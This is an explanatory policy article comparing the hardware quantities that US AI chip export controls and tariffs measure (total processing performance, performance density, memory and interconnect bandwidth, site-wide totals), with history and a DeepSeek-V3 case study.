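# Which hardware quantity should AI rules measure? Computing throughput, performance density, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth compared

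## Why must a hardware rule choose a number, and what can it measure?

AI chips are processors built for the huge volumes of simple arithmetic that neural networks require. Developers use tens of thousands of them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its "weights") until it performs well, and use them again to run the finished model for customers. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Any such restriction has to state which chips it covers. BIS does this with measured quantities, which it has changed several times because each reflects only one feature of a chip.

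The usual argument for regulating chips rather than data or software is based on chips being physical goods. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point to four properties. First, large collections of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm (the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s). Third, few firms make the hardware. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Fourth, inspectors can count chips and measure what each one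 can do.

Regulating chips still leaves gaps in the oversight of AI. Sastry and colleagues concede that a small, specialised model can be dangerous even if it uses little computing power, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its customers run there.

A hardware rule also differs from a training rule in that it measures a rate rather than a total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it, a total that accumulates over weeks or months. A hardware rule measures how fast a machine can calculate or move data, regardless of what its owner later does with it.

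If a rule listed chips by product name, a manufacturer could escape it by renaming a chip or releasing a nearly identical successor. A US tariff from January 2026 avoids this problem by defining chips by their performance. President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), put a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips. According to *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, by the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, the accompanying fact sheet described the tariff as applying to two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but the legal coverage depends on performance specifications. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, gives the two ranges covered. The first includes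 chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the US score for a chip's calculating speed) between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second includes chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

An H200 under another name would still be subject to the duty. But a chip with the H200's calculating speed and 5,100 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would escape it by falling between the two bands. A far more powerful chip would escape it too. Chipmakers can't avoid a numerical rule by renaming a chip, but whether they can avoid it by redesigning the chip depends on which quantity the government picks and where it draws the line.

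### The parts of a chip and the quantity that measures each

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first designed for drawing images. A GPU performs the same operation on many pieces of data at once, which suits neural networks because nearly all of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia adapted its products to this work. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units called Tensor Cores. Each first-generation unit could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At a billion ticks per second, one unit performs 128 billion operations per second, and a chip has hundreds of units. Multiplying the number of units by the operations per tick and the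 clock rate gives the chip's peak throughput, the most operations it could in theory perform per second.

A chip's peak throughput means little unless the number format is stated. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits (binary digits). The format FP16 ("floating point, 16 bits") has 65,536 possible bit patterns, FP8 has 256 and FP4 has only 16. Shorter formats are less precise, but they take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can perform more operations per second with them. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, and Nvidia's matrix units have supported FP4 since 2024. The same chip therefore has several peak figures, one for each format. Comparing a new chip's FP4 figure with an older chip's FP16 figure exaggerates progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the growth of Nvidia's performance, for mixing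 formats in this way and arriving at nearly double the rate of improvement that they find. TPP adjusts for the format by multiplying operations per second by the bit length of the operation.

The circuits sit on a die, a thin piece of silicon. Optical equipment prints them, and the area it can expose at one time limits the size of a single die. Nvidia has reached that limit, and since its Blackwell generation of 2024 it has joined more than one die in a single product. TPP measures the calculating power of the whole product. Performance density divides TPP by the die area in square millimetres, so it measures how much calculating power the maker has fitted into each square millimetre of silicon.

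A processor die holds little memory, so the weights of a large model sit in separate memory chips, called DRAM, and the processor has to fetch them from there. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack and mount beside the processor. Cheaper products use a graphics memory called GDDR, which moves data more slowly. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, in gigabytes per second. It is distinct from memory capacity, which is how much data the memory can hold.

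Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data with one another over links such as Nvidia's NVLink or the industry-standard PCI Express. A processor may reach distant memory through a network, which can blur the boundary between memory traffic and chip-to-chip traffic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) settles such cases by counting any traffic between the processor and DRAM as memory bandwidth if it does not count as interconnect bandwidth.

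A government can also measure the combined computing power of a data centre rather than that of a single chip. A 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, but export law has since adopted an aggregate threshold. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a licence requirement, in force since 19 November 2026, for chips bound for data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. That total equals about 758 H100s, at about 15,824 TPP each.

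### Peak and delivered performance

Peak throughput assumes that every matrix unit works on every tick of the clock. Real programs fall short, often because the units stand idle while data travels to them. To a first approximation, the time a chip needs for a piece of work is the longer of two times:

- the number of operations divided by peak throughput;
- the number of bytes that must cross from memory divided by memory bandwidth.

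If a task's arithmetic takes longer than its data movement, arithmetic limits the work, and a chip with more peak throughput will finish sooner. Extra matrix units don't speed it up when data movement takes longer. Which one takes longer depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches.

The main kinds of AI work differ greatly in what limits their speed. In training, the chip processes many examples together, so it uses each weight it fetches in many calculations, and arithmetic tends to be the limit. Training a large model also spreads the work over thousands of chips that must repeatedly combine their results, so slow links between them can delay the whole cluster.

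Running a trained language model, called inference, has two stages. The model handles text as tokens, short pieces about the length of a word or less. In the first stage, prefill, it processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches on hundreds or thousands of them, and arithmetic is usually the limit. In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to go through the weights again for every new token but does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit. Operators ease this limit by processing many users' requests together, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them, but the chip must still read separate stored data for each conversation.

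McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, when discussing export controls, that training needs both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, while memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP for inference. Google estimated that inference took 60 percent of the energy the company spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

McGuire also gives an example of how far peak and delivered performance can diverge. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H200, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put its performance at only 60 percent of the Nvidia chip's. By that estimate, TPP overstates the Huawei chip's relative performance by a third. McGuire names the comparison chip as the H100 in one place and the H200 in another, though the two differ mainly in memory. The estimate is also one company's judgement, and it does not separate the effect of the chip's hardware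 from that of its software, which also affects how busy the matrix units stay.

Regulators have preferred peak figures partly because delivered performance depends on software. Peak throughput follows from the chip's design, whereas delivered performance also varies with the model, the program and the engineers' skill, and can rise after the sale with no change to the chip.

### Five tests for a quantity

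The first test of a quantity for use in law is whether it tracks AI capability as well as describing the chip accurately, because governments are worried about what AI can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated concern in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule, is that foreign companies could train and run advanced models that help to develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. A hardware figure measures that risk only indirectly. More computing power has reliably produced better models on average, but, as Sastry and colleagues point out, the statistical laws that describe this trend do not always predict how well a model will do at a particular task.

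A rule is also hard to circumvent if manufacturers cannot lower the quantity it measures without making the chip worse at AI work. Otherwise, they can lower that quantity and keep the performance customers want.

The third test is whether an outsider can verify the quantity, which is easier for chip-level quantities. Ansari notes that governments in Europe, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. Chips can now be checked independently under the January 2026 rule. An exporter who wants BIS to consider a sale to China case by case must have a US laboratory with no financial stake in the deal test samples from every shipment. The laboratory confirms TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor. Laboratory tests cannot confirm the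 total in a foreign data centre, because an inspector would have to know how many chips are in the building and who is renting them.

A fourth test is whether a limit on the quantity would spare harmless products. Video games, weather forecasting and online shopping all use fast processors. In its November 2026 rule, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and posts for social media users. It had to define that exemption by use, because the chips involved may be the same ones that train language models.

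The last test is durability, or whether the number keeps its meaning as technology changes. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP16 throughput of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If a government sets its threshold at the level of today's best chip and those trends hold for five years, the best chip will then reach about eleven times a throughput threshold but a little under three times a memory-bandwidth threshold. A fixed throughput threshold therefore goes out of date much sooner than a memory-bandwidth one, and officials have to keep revising it.

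These tests can conflict. A threshold low enough to stop a buyer from building a powerful cluster out of many weaker chips will also cover some gaming graphics cards, which contain the same kind of matrix unit. When BIS tightened its chip parameters in October 2023, it added an exemption for consumer chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exemption spares harmless products, but it also makes coverage depend on the market for which a company designs and sells a chip, which no laboratory can measure and the company partly controls.

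The table sets out the candidate quantities and the rules that have used them.

| Quantity | Unit | Kind of rule that has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | Operations per second | An input to TPP in US export controls |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Trillions of operations per second × bit length | US chip export licensing; US chip tariff (2026) |
| Performance density | TPP per square millimetre of die | US chip export licensing |
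| Memory bandwidth | Gigabytes per second | US licence review for chip sales to China (2026); US chip tariff (2026) |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Gigabytes per second | US chip export licensing (2022–2023) |
| Site-wide total | Aggregate TPP, or operations per second | US export licensing for chips in data centres (2026); US cluster reporting (2023 order, revoked) |

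## How is total processing performance calculated, and why did it replace older scores?

US officials restricted exports of fast computers decades before they restricted AI chips, because they feared that foreign laboratories would use the machines to simulate nuclear explosions or break codes. They scored the complete computer rather than its chips, first by composite theoretical performance and later by adjusted peak performance. These scores differ from total processing performance (TPP) mainly in how they treat arithmetic on short numbers. Composite theoretical performance counted it generously and adjusted peak performance ignores it, while TPP counts each operation in proportion to the length of the numbers it uses.

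### Composite theoretical performance

Composite theoretical performance (CTP) came in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The method appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that retired the score. An exporter took the fastest rate at which each processing element could calculate and multiplied it by a weight for the length of the numbers:

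weight = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)

CTP counted a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter then added up the machine's computing elements, counting the fastest in full and each further element that shared its memory at 75 percent. If the elements were joined only by data channels, that share fell from 75 to 30 percent as the number of elements grew, and it could fall further if the channels carried less than 20 megabytes per second. CTP thus made a small allowance for interconnect bandwidth, which BIS would later control directly.

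*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes how the government repeatedly raised the threshold. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, and in 1994 the line rose to 1,500. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, it started at 7,000 MTOPS. The government announced an increase to 12,300 in July 1999 and four more by January 2002, to 20,000, 28,000, 85,000 and 190,000. Over those six years the limit doubled about every 15 months, slightly faster than the FP16 throughput of Nvidia's best chips has grown since. Limits for other destinations also rose quickly. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, set the limit for a lower-risk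 group of countries at 45,000 MTOPS in October 2000, up from the 33,000 set seven months earlier.

Ordinary products kept exceeding the threshold. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, well above the level that had defined a supercomputer ten years before. The 2002 increase in the threshold reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 of these processors scored 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit the government set. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, objected that officials were choosing thresholds based on what was already on sale, without working out which military uses each level of performance would allow.

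Critics also doubted that MTOPS measured the right thing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that it indicated a machine's raw speed, not how fast the machine would run a given application. GAO later added that it left out how long a computer takes to retrieve data from memory and how its processors are connected. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese buyers were linking lower-end computers into clusters to get more power than any one of them offered. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no single parameter could measure such systems adequately and that the government should drop the control. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect benchmark was better than none and that MTOPS gave everyone a common way to classify machines.

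### Adjusted peak performance

The government kept the control but changed how it calculated a computer's performance. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology, agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). BIS put the change into US law in April 2006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to distinguish vector supercomputers from clusters of ordinary microprocessors, which CTP had treated as equals. Vector supercomputers, which companies built to order, could apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were especially useful for military research. The clusters were cheap and available everywhere. By then, ordinary microprocessors had gained multimedia instructions that performed short-number arithmetic very quickly. Including those operations overstated the machines'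 value for scientific computing by up to a factor of two.

APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, so it leaves out arithmetic on shorter numbers. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate for these operations, in trillions per second, and multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. The score is the sum over all processors, in "weighted teraflops". The 2006 threshold was 0.75, so a machine with vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and one without them at 2.5 trillion.

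The two weights adjusted peak speed to reflect delivered performance. Officials had studied benchmark results and found that vector machines did more useful work than other machines with the same peak speed. BIS described the figure of 0.3 as a rough approximation. Officials also considered including memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth in the formula, but decided against it because the alternatives were hard to define or required manufacturers to hand over even more proprietary data.

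APP was easier to calculate than CTP, but the government still had to justify and update the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's case for the new level did not fully meet the requirements Congress had set in law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the level again.

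For AI, the 64-bit requirement is a much bigger problem than the level of the threshold. Neural networks do not need the 64-bit precision that physical simulations often require. A designer can replace a chip's 64-bit circuits with units for shorter formats, which makes the chip better for AI but lowers its APP. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it trains neural networks.

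Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 64-bit units have become a low priority for Nvidia. In their comparison of two 2025 chips, AMD's MI355X is 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at FP16 but almost 63 times as fast at 64 bits. If both chips received the same weight, APP would rate the AMD chip almost 63 times as high, though the two perform about equally at FP16, a format that developers use for training. BIS has kept APP for computers that do 64-bit work and introduced a separate measure for AI chips.

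### The formula for total processing performance

The first version of that measure came with the October 2022 controls on AI chips, when BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Companies complained that there were several ways to count the operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) responded by naming the product "total processing performance" and defining each part of it:

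TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can perform per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the result (D = A × B + C), which is the step that matrix multiplication repeats. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a data sheet gives a figure in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or TOPS (trillions of operations per second), the figure usually includes the doubling already, and the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length.

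The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits for accuracy, which counts as a 16-bit operation. Multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number counts as an 8-bit operation.

If a chip has several processing units, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and adds them up. If the chip supports several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The throughput must be the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A company therefore cannot advertise one speed and report a lower one. Some chips can process matrices with many zeros faster, but only their ordinary "dense" speed counts.

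Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion dense operations per second at FP16, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,824. At FP8 it performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, which differs slightly because of rounding. Both results are about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold BIS has used to control AI chips since 2022. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

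The two results agree because engineers design matrix units to take in a roughly fixed number of bits per clock cycle. If each number is half as long, twice as many fit, so the throughput doubles and the product of throughput and length stays the same. The weights in CTP did not keep the score constant in this way. Applied to the H100, they would give 495 at 16 bits and 825 at 8 bits, an increase of two-thirds because the chip supports a shorter format.

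### When the formats stop agreeing

Chip designers don't have to double the speed each time the bit length halves. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists the speeds of eight-chip servers. The table below divides those speeds by eight to give figures for Nvidia's B200 and B300. Both chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200.

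| Chip | Format | Dense throughput (TFLOPS) | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | FP16 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| H100 and H200 | FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| B200 | FP8 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B200 | FP4 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 |
| B300 | FP8 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300 | FP4 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |

The B200 follows the usual pattern down to 4 bits. In the B300, Nvidia made FP4 three times as fast as FP8 instead of twice as fast. Since the highest result counts, the B300's TPP is 50 percent above the B200's, although the two chips are equally fast at FP8. The choice of format also changes how far the B300 leads the H200. By these figures it has 3.4 times the TPP but only 2.3 times the FP8 speed. (Del Sozzo and colleagues put the lead in TPP at 3.54, which implies a slightly higher FP4 speed of about 14,000 TFLOPS.)

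Which figure is more informative depends on whether developers can use the extra FP4 speed. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that, as of December 2025, they mostly could not. No flagship model was known to have been trained in FP4, and most developers still trained in 16-bit formats. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers in its GPT-OSS models, but mixed them with longer ones, so the chip's FP8 units had to do the calculations.

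FP4 helps more clearly in running a finished model, because 4-bit weights take half as long to fetch from memory as 8-bit weights. But a Hopper chip can get the same benefit by storing the weights in 4 bits and calculating in 8. The B300's FP4 units therefore add little in the memory-limited decode stage, though they could speed up prefill.

This evidence is limited because it rests partly on conversations with unnamed industry experts, and Blackwell chips had been in use for only about a year. Nvidia's researchers had already trained a 12-billion-parameter model with a 4-bit format and reported no significant loss of quality compared with FP8. If large developers also train in 4-bit formats, the B300's TPP will better reflect what the chip can do.

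The choice of measure matters for policy as well as for comparing products. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips were counted at their FP8 speed, and 49 times as much if they were counted at their FP4 speed. An earlier IFP estimate based on TPP was 31 times as much.

TPP can also understate the difference between two chips. A chip with the H100's FP16 speed but no FP8 units would have almost the same TPP as the H100, but a developer who could train in 8 bits would get twice as many operations per second from the H100. This is because TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, even though both are equally useful for a model that trains equally well in either format.

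### A single fixed format

IFP avoids some of these problems in its own comparisons by using FP8 for all recent chips. A government could likewise set its threshold in FP8 operations per second. The scores would then compare chips in the same format, and a chip wouldn't count as more powerful because of a format that few developers use.

The history of APP is a good reason not to write one format into law. A 64-bit rule made sense for simulations but became almost meaningless for AI. An FP8 rule would give manufacturers a reason to slow down their FP8 units while keeping FP16 and FP4 fast. It would also need a special provision for chips with no FP8 units. IFP had to use FP16 for two such chips, Nvidia's older A100 and V100. If training moves from 8 bits to 4, as it has been moving from 16 to 8, officials would have to rewrite the rule.

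Because TPP takes the highest result across all formats, a manufacturer can lower a chip's score only by slowing the format that sets it. However, the score is too high for a chip like the B300 when its fastest format is of little use. For a licensing threshold, a score that is too high seems better than one that is too low. Even at FP8, the B300 would score more than seven times the 4,800 threshold, so the inflated score doesn't affect whether it needs a licence. For estimating a country's computing power, FP8 performance is probably the better measure for now.

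### Sparse operations

TPP excludes the extra speed a chip can gain from "sparse" operations. Many of the weights in a neural network are close to zero, and developers can set some of them to exactly zero without much harm. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which can double a chip's theoretical peak speed. If BIS counted sparse operations, the H100's TPP would be about 31,700.

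BIS counts only dense operations. The chip designer Qualcomm (2025) measures its own products the same way and calls dense operations per second the "true hardware performance" of a processor. This makes sense because a chip doesn't perform the multiplications it skips, and a model without the right pattern of zeros runs no faster. Counting sparse speed would double the scores of chips that can skip zeros and leave other chips' scores unchanged, even when both ran the same dense model at the same speed.

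There is still a case for counting sparse speed. A developer who prunes a model to fit the required sparsity pattern gains speed that TPP doesn't reflect. In principle, a manufacturer could keep a chip's dense speed under the threshold and make its sparse processing faster. That would become a serious gap in the rule if developers of the most capable models began to rely on sparse arithmetic.

Dense and sparse speeds are easy to confuse, which is one reason for BIS to specify which it means. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 TFLOPS for dense FP16 work, so eight of them should reach about 2.5 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second). IFP's cost comparison lists an eight-chip A100 server at 5 petaFLOPS, which matches the sparse rating, but uses dense figures for the newer chips.

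### What TPP captures and what it leaves out

TPP is easy to verify. Anyone with a data sheet can calculate it in a minute, whereas CTP required an exporter to work out which processing elements could run at the same time and how fast the channels between them were. TPP is also closer than either older score to measuring what AI training mostly needs, which is fast matrix multiplication in short number formats.

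TPP thresholds become outdated as chips improve, just as MTOPS thresholds did, but officials have responded differently. In the 1990s the government kept raising the MTOPS threshold so that companies could keep selling ordinary computers. BIS left the TPP threshold at 4,800 while the TPP of Nvidia's best chip rose from about 15,800 to more than 50,000, and in 2023 it added lower thresholds for some chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States eventually had 23.6 times the TPP of the most powerful one the company could export under the 2025 rules. The ratio fell to 3.54 when the government agreed to H200 exports in December 2025, without changing the formula or the threshold.

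TPP does not measure memory. The H100 and H200 contain the same processor die and have the same TPP, so a rule based on TPP alone treats them the same. But the H200 has newer memory with about 40 percent more bandwidth and roughly twice the capacity, and Nvidia reports that it runs large language models up to twice as fast as the H100.

Links between chips can make as large a difference. Nvidia tested a large model that had to respond quickly to users, which requires chips to exchange data constantly. When it expanded a group of H200s from 8 chips to as many as 64 without fast links between them, the share of their processing capacity in use fell by a factor of 3.5, even though each chip's TPP stayed the same. Software matters too. According to IFP, Huawei's chips fall further behind Nvidia's in practice than on paper because their software tends to malfunction, particularly in large clusters.

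APP used weights of 0.9 and 0.3 to try to correct for this kind of difference, and TPP has no equivalent. Such weights would be hard to maintain for AI chips, because officials would need a separate one for each design and kind of work.

### More chips below the line

A buyer who can't get a chip above a TPP threshold can buy several chips below it. Four chips with a TPP of 4,799 each would have a higher combined TPP than one H100. To supply such chips, a manufacturer only has to slow down an existing chip or sell a smaller one. Buyers had got around MTOPS limits the same way, and the 2006 rules did not prevent it, because exporters did not have to calculate a combined APP for processors joined by an ordinary local network.

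IFP's server figures give a rough idea of the method's cost. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, needs no export licence. A server with eight V100s has a total TPP of about 16,000, and one with eight H200s has about 128,000. Matching the H200 server therefore takes eight V100 servers, or 64 chips instead of 8. At the median cloud prices IFP collected, the eight V100 servers cost about a third more to rent than the H200 server. They also draw 2.7 times as much power.

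The true penalty is larger because the buyer has to connect 64 chips instead of 8 and will lose some performance in the links between them. V100s also have no FP8 units, so 64 of them would train in 8 bits at only about half the speed of the H200 server, despite the equal TPP. A buyer with enough money and electricity could still accept these drawbacks, and newer chips designed to fall just below the threshold would be more efficient than the V100. IFP concludes that for chips that can form similar networks, performance per dollar matters more than the performance of any one chip.

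In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence only for chips that had both a high processing score and fast links to other chips, on the theory that slow links would make large clusters inefficient. A year later, BIS wrote that buyers could match the restricted chips by combining a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. It dropped the condition on links and added one on performance density, which brings some chips under control at a total processing performance (TPP) as low as 1,600.

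TPP makes it easy to see how much computing power a buyer is accumulating, because the scores of separate chips add up without the discounts that CTP applied. Licence applicants must already report the combined TPP of all the chips in each item they want to export, according to the copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. But a chip below every threshold may need no licence, in which case nobody has to report a total.

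## Why was interconnect bandwidth controlled first and then dropped?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule that introduced the US controls on AI chips, required a licence for exports to China if a chip met both of these conditions:

- it scored 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later renamed TPP;
- it could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, counting both directions and all its inputs and outputs.

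Traffic between a chip and its DRAM did not count towards the 600 GB/s threshold. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach that speed, so a manufacturer could not comply by limiting the speed through a software setting that the buyer could later change. BIS intended to refuse most licence applications.

BIS wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputers for military use and surveillance. AI and supercomputers both depend on large numbers of chips working together, so restricting link speed seemed sensible. How much slow links hold back a cluster depends on how developers divide the work among the chips.

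### What slower links cost in training

A single Nvidia H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, would have needed about 300 years to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024. Developers split such work among thousands of chips, usually by combining several methods, each of which puts a different load on the links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's NVLink connections carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Half of that capacity runs in each direction, so an H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second and an H100 can send 450.

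In data parallelism, every chip has a copy of the model and processes different training examples. After each step, the chips average their gradients (the adjustments each has calculated for the weights) so the copies stay identical. With a common method, each chip sends about twice the size of the gradients. For a model with 10 billion weights and two bytes per gradient, that is 40 gigabytes, which takes 0.09 seconds over the H100's links and 0.2 seconds over the H800's. The difference hardly matters if each step involves several seconds of arithmetic. Chips can also start sending the gradients for some layers while still calculating the others.

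Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among several chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer before they can continue. They can do little other work during these exchanges, so slow links delay the work more here. If chips spent a fifth of their time on these exchanges over the H100's links, the same work would take 25 percent longer over the H800's. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a single server, where the links are fastest.

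Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers of the model. A chip passes on only the output of its last layer, which takes much less bandwidth. The main drawback is idle time, because chips late in the sequence have to wait for the first results to reach them.

Expert parallelism is used for "mixture of experts" models, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. It puts the experts on different chips, so in almost every layer the chips have to send each token's data to the chosen experts and collect the results. Much of this traffic crosses the slower network between servers.

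Software can hide some of these delays by having a chip work on one batch of data while another is in transit. Without such overlap, a training step takes the calculation time plus the communication time. With perfect overlap, it takes only the longer of the two, so slower links add almost no training time until communication takes longer than calculation. After that, any further slowdown lengthens training.

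### The weakness of an "and" condition

A rule that applies only when two figures are both above their thresholds can be avoided by lowering either one, so a designer who wants to export a chip will lower the one customers will miss less. To bring the H100's TPP below 4,800, Nvidia would have had to give up 70 percent of the chip's arithmetic speed. Instead it cut NVLink from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, which left room under the 600 limit for the chip's other connections. The H800 kept the H100's speed in the short number formats that AI uses. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, judged that chips altered this way performed almost identically to the originals in real AI applications.

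If BIS had written "or", Nvidia would have had to lower both figures. But an "or" condition also covers more products that pose little risk. For example, the network switches that DeepSeek used mainly forward data, but each has 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second. Counting both directions, that is 6,400 gigabytes per second, more than ten times the threshold.

BIS did use "or" in a lower tier of the same rule, which covered chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second or at least 150 gigabytes per second of link speed. Many ordinary processors reach one of those figures. BIS could set the thresholds so low because it applied only its anti-terrorism controls to this tier, and those controls apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

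### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a leading model trained on chips with reduced links. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for the main phase, which covered 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading American models at the time.

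DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow to make it efficient. They divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. As a result, communication took about as long as calculation, and the chips would have spent about half their time waiting for data if the two had not overlapped.

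The engineers first reduced the traffic. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts, and the engineers required those eight to sit on no more than four servers. A token's data crossed the network once per server, then reached the right chips over NVLink. They also sent the data to the experts in FP8, which halved its size compared with a 16-bit format. To hide the remaining delay, they wrote DualPipe, a scheduling program that feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends and calculates with one batch while another is in transit. DeepSeek reports that this hid nearly all the communication.

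These workarounds had drawbacks. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each H800, or 15 percent, to manage communication, and the matrix units inside them went unused. DualPipe also had to keep two copies of the model's weights, and the four-server limit restricted which experts the model could combine. Export controls did not cause all of this, because a cluster of H100s would also have had to move data between servers, and DeepSeek would probably have reserved some processing units for that too.

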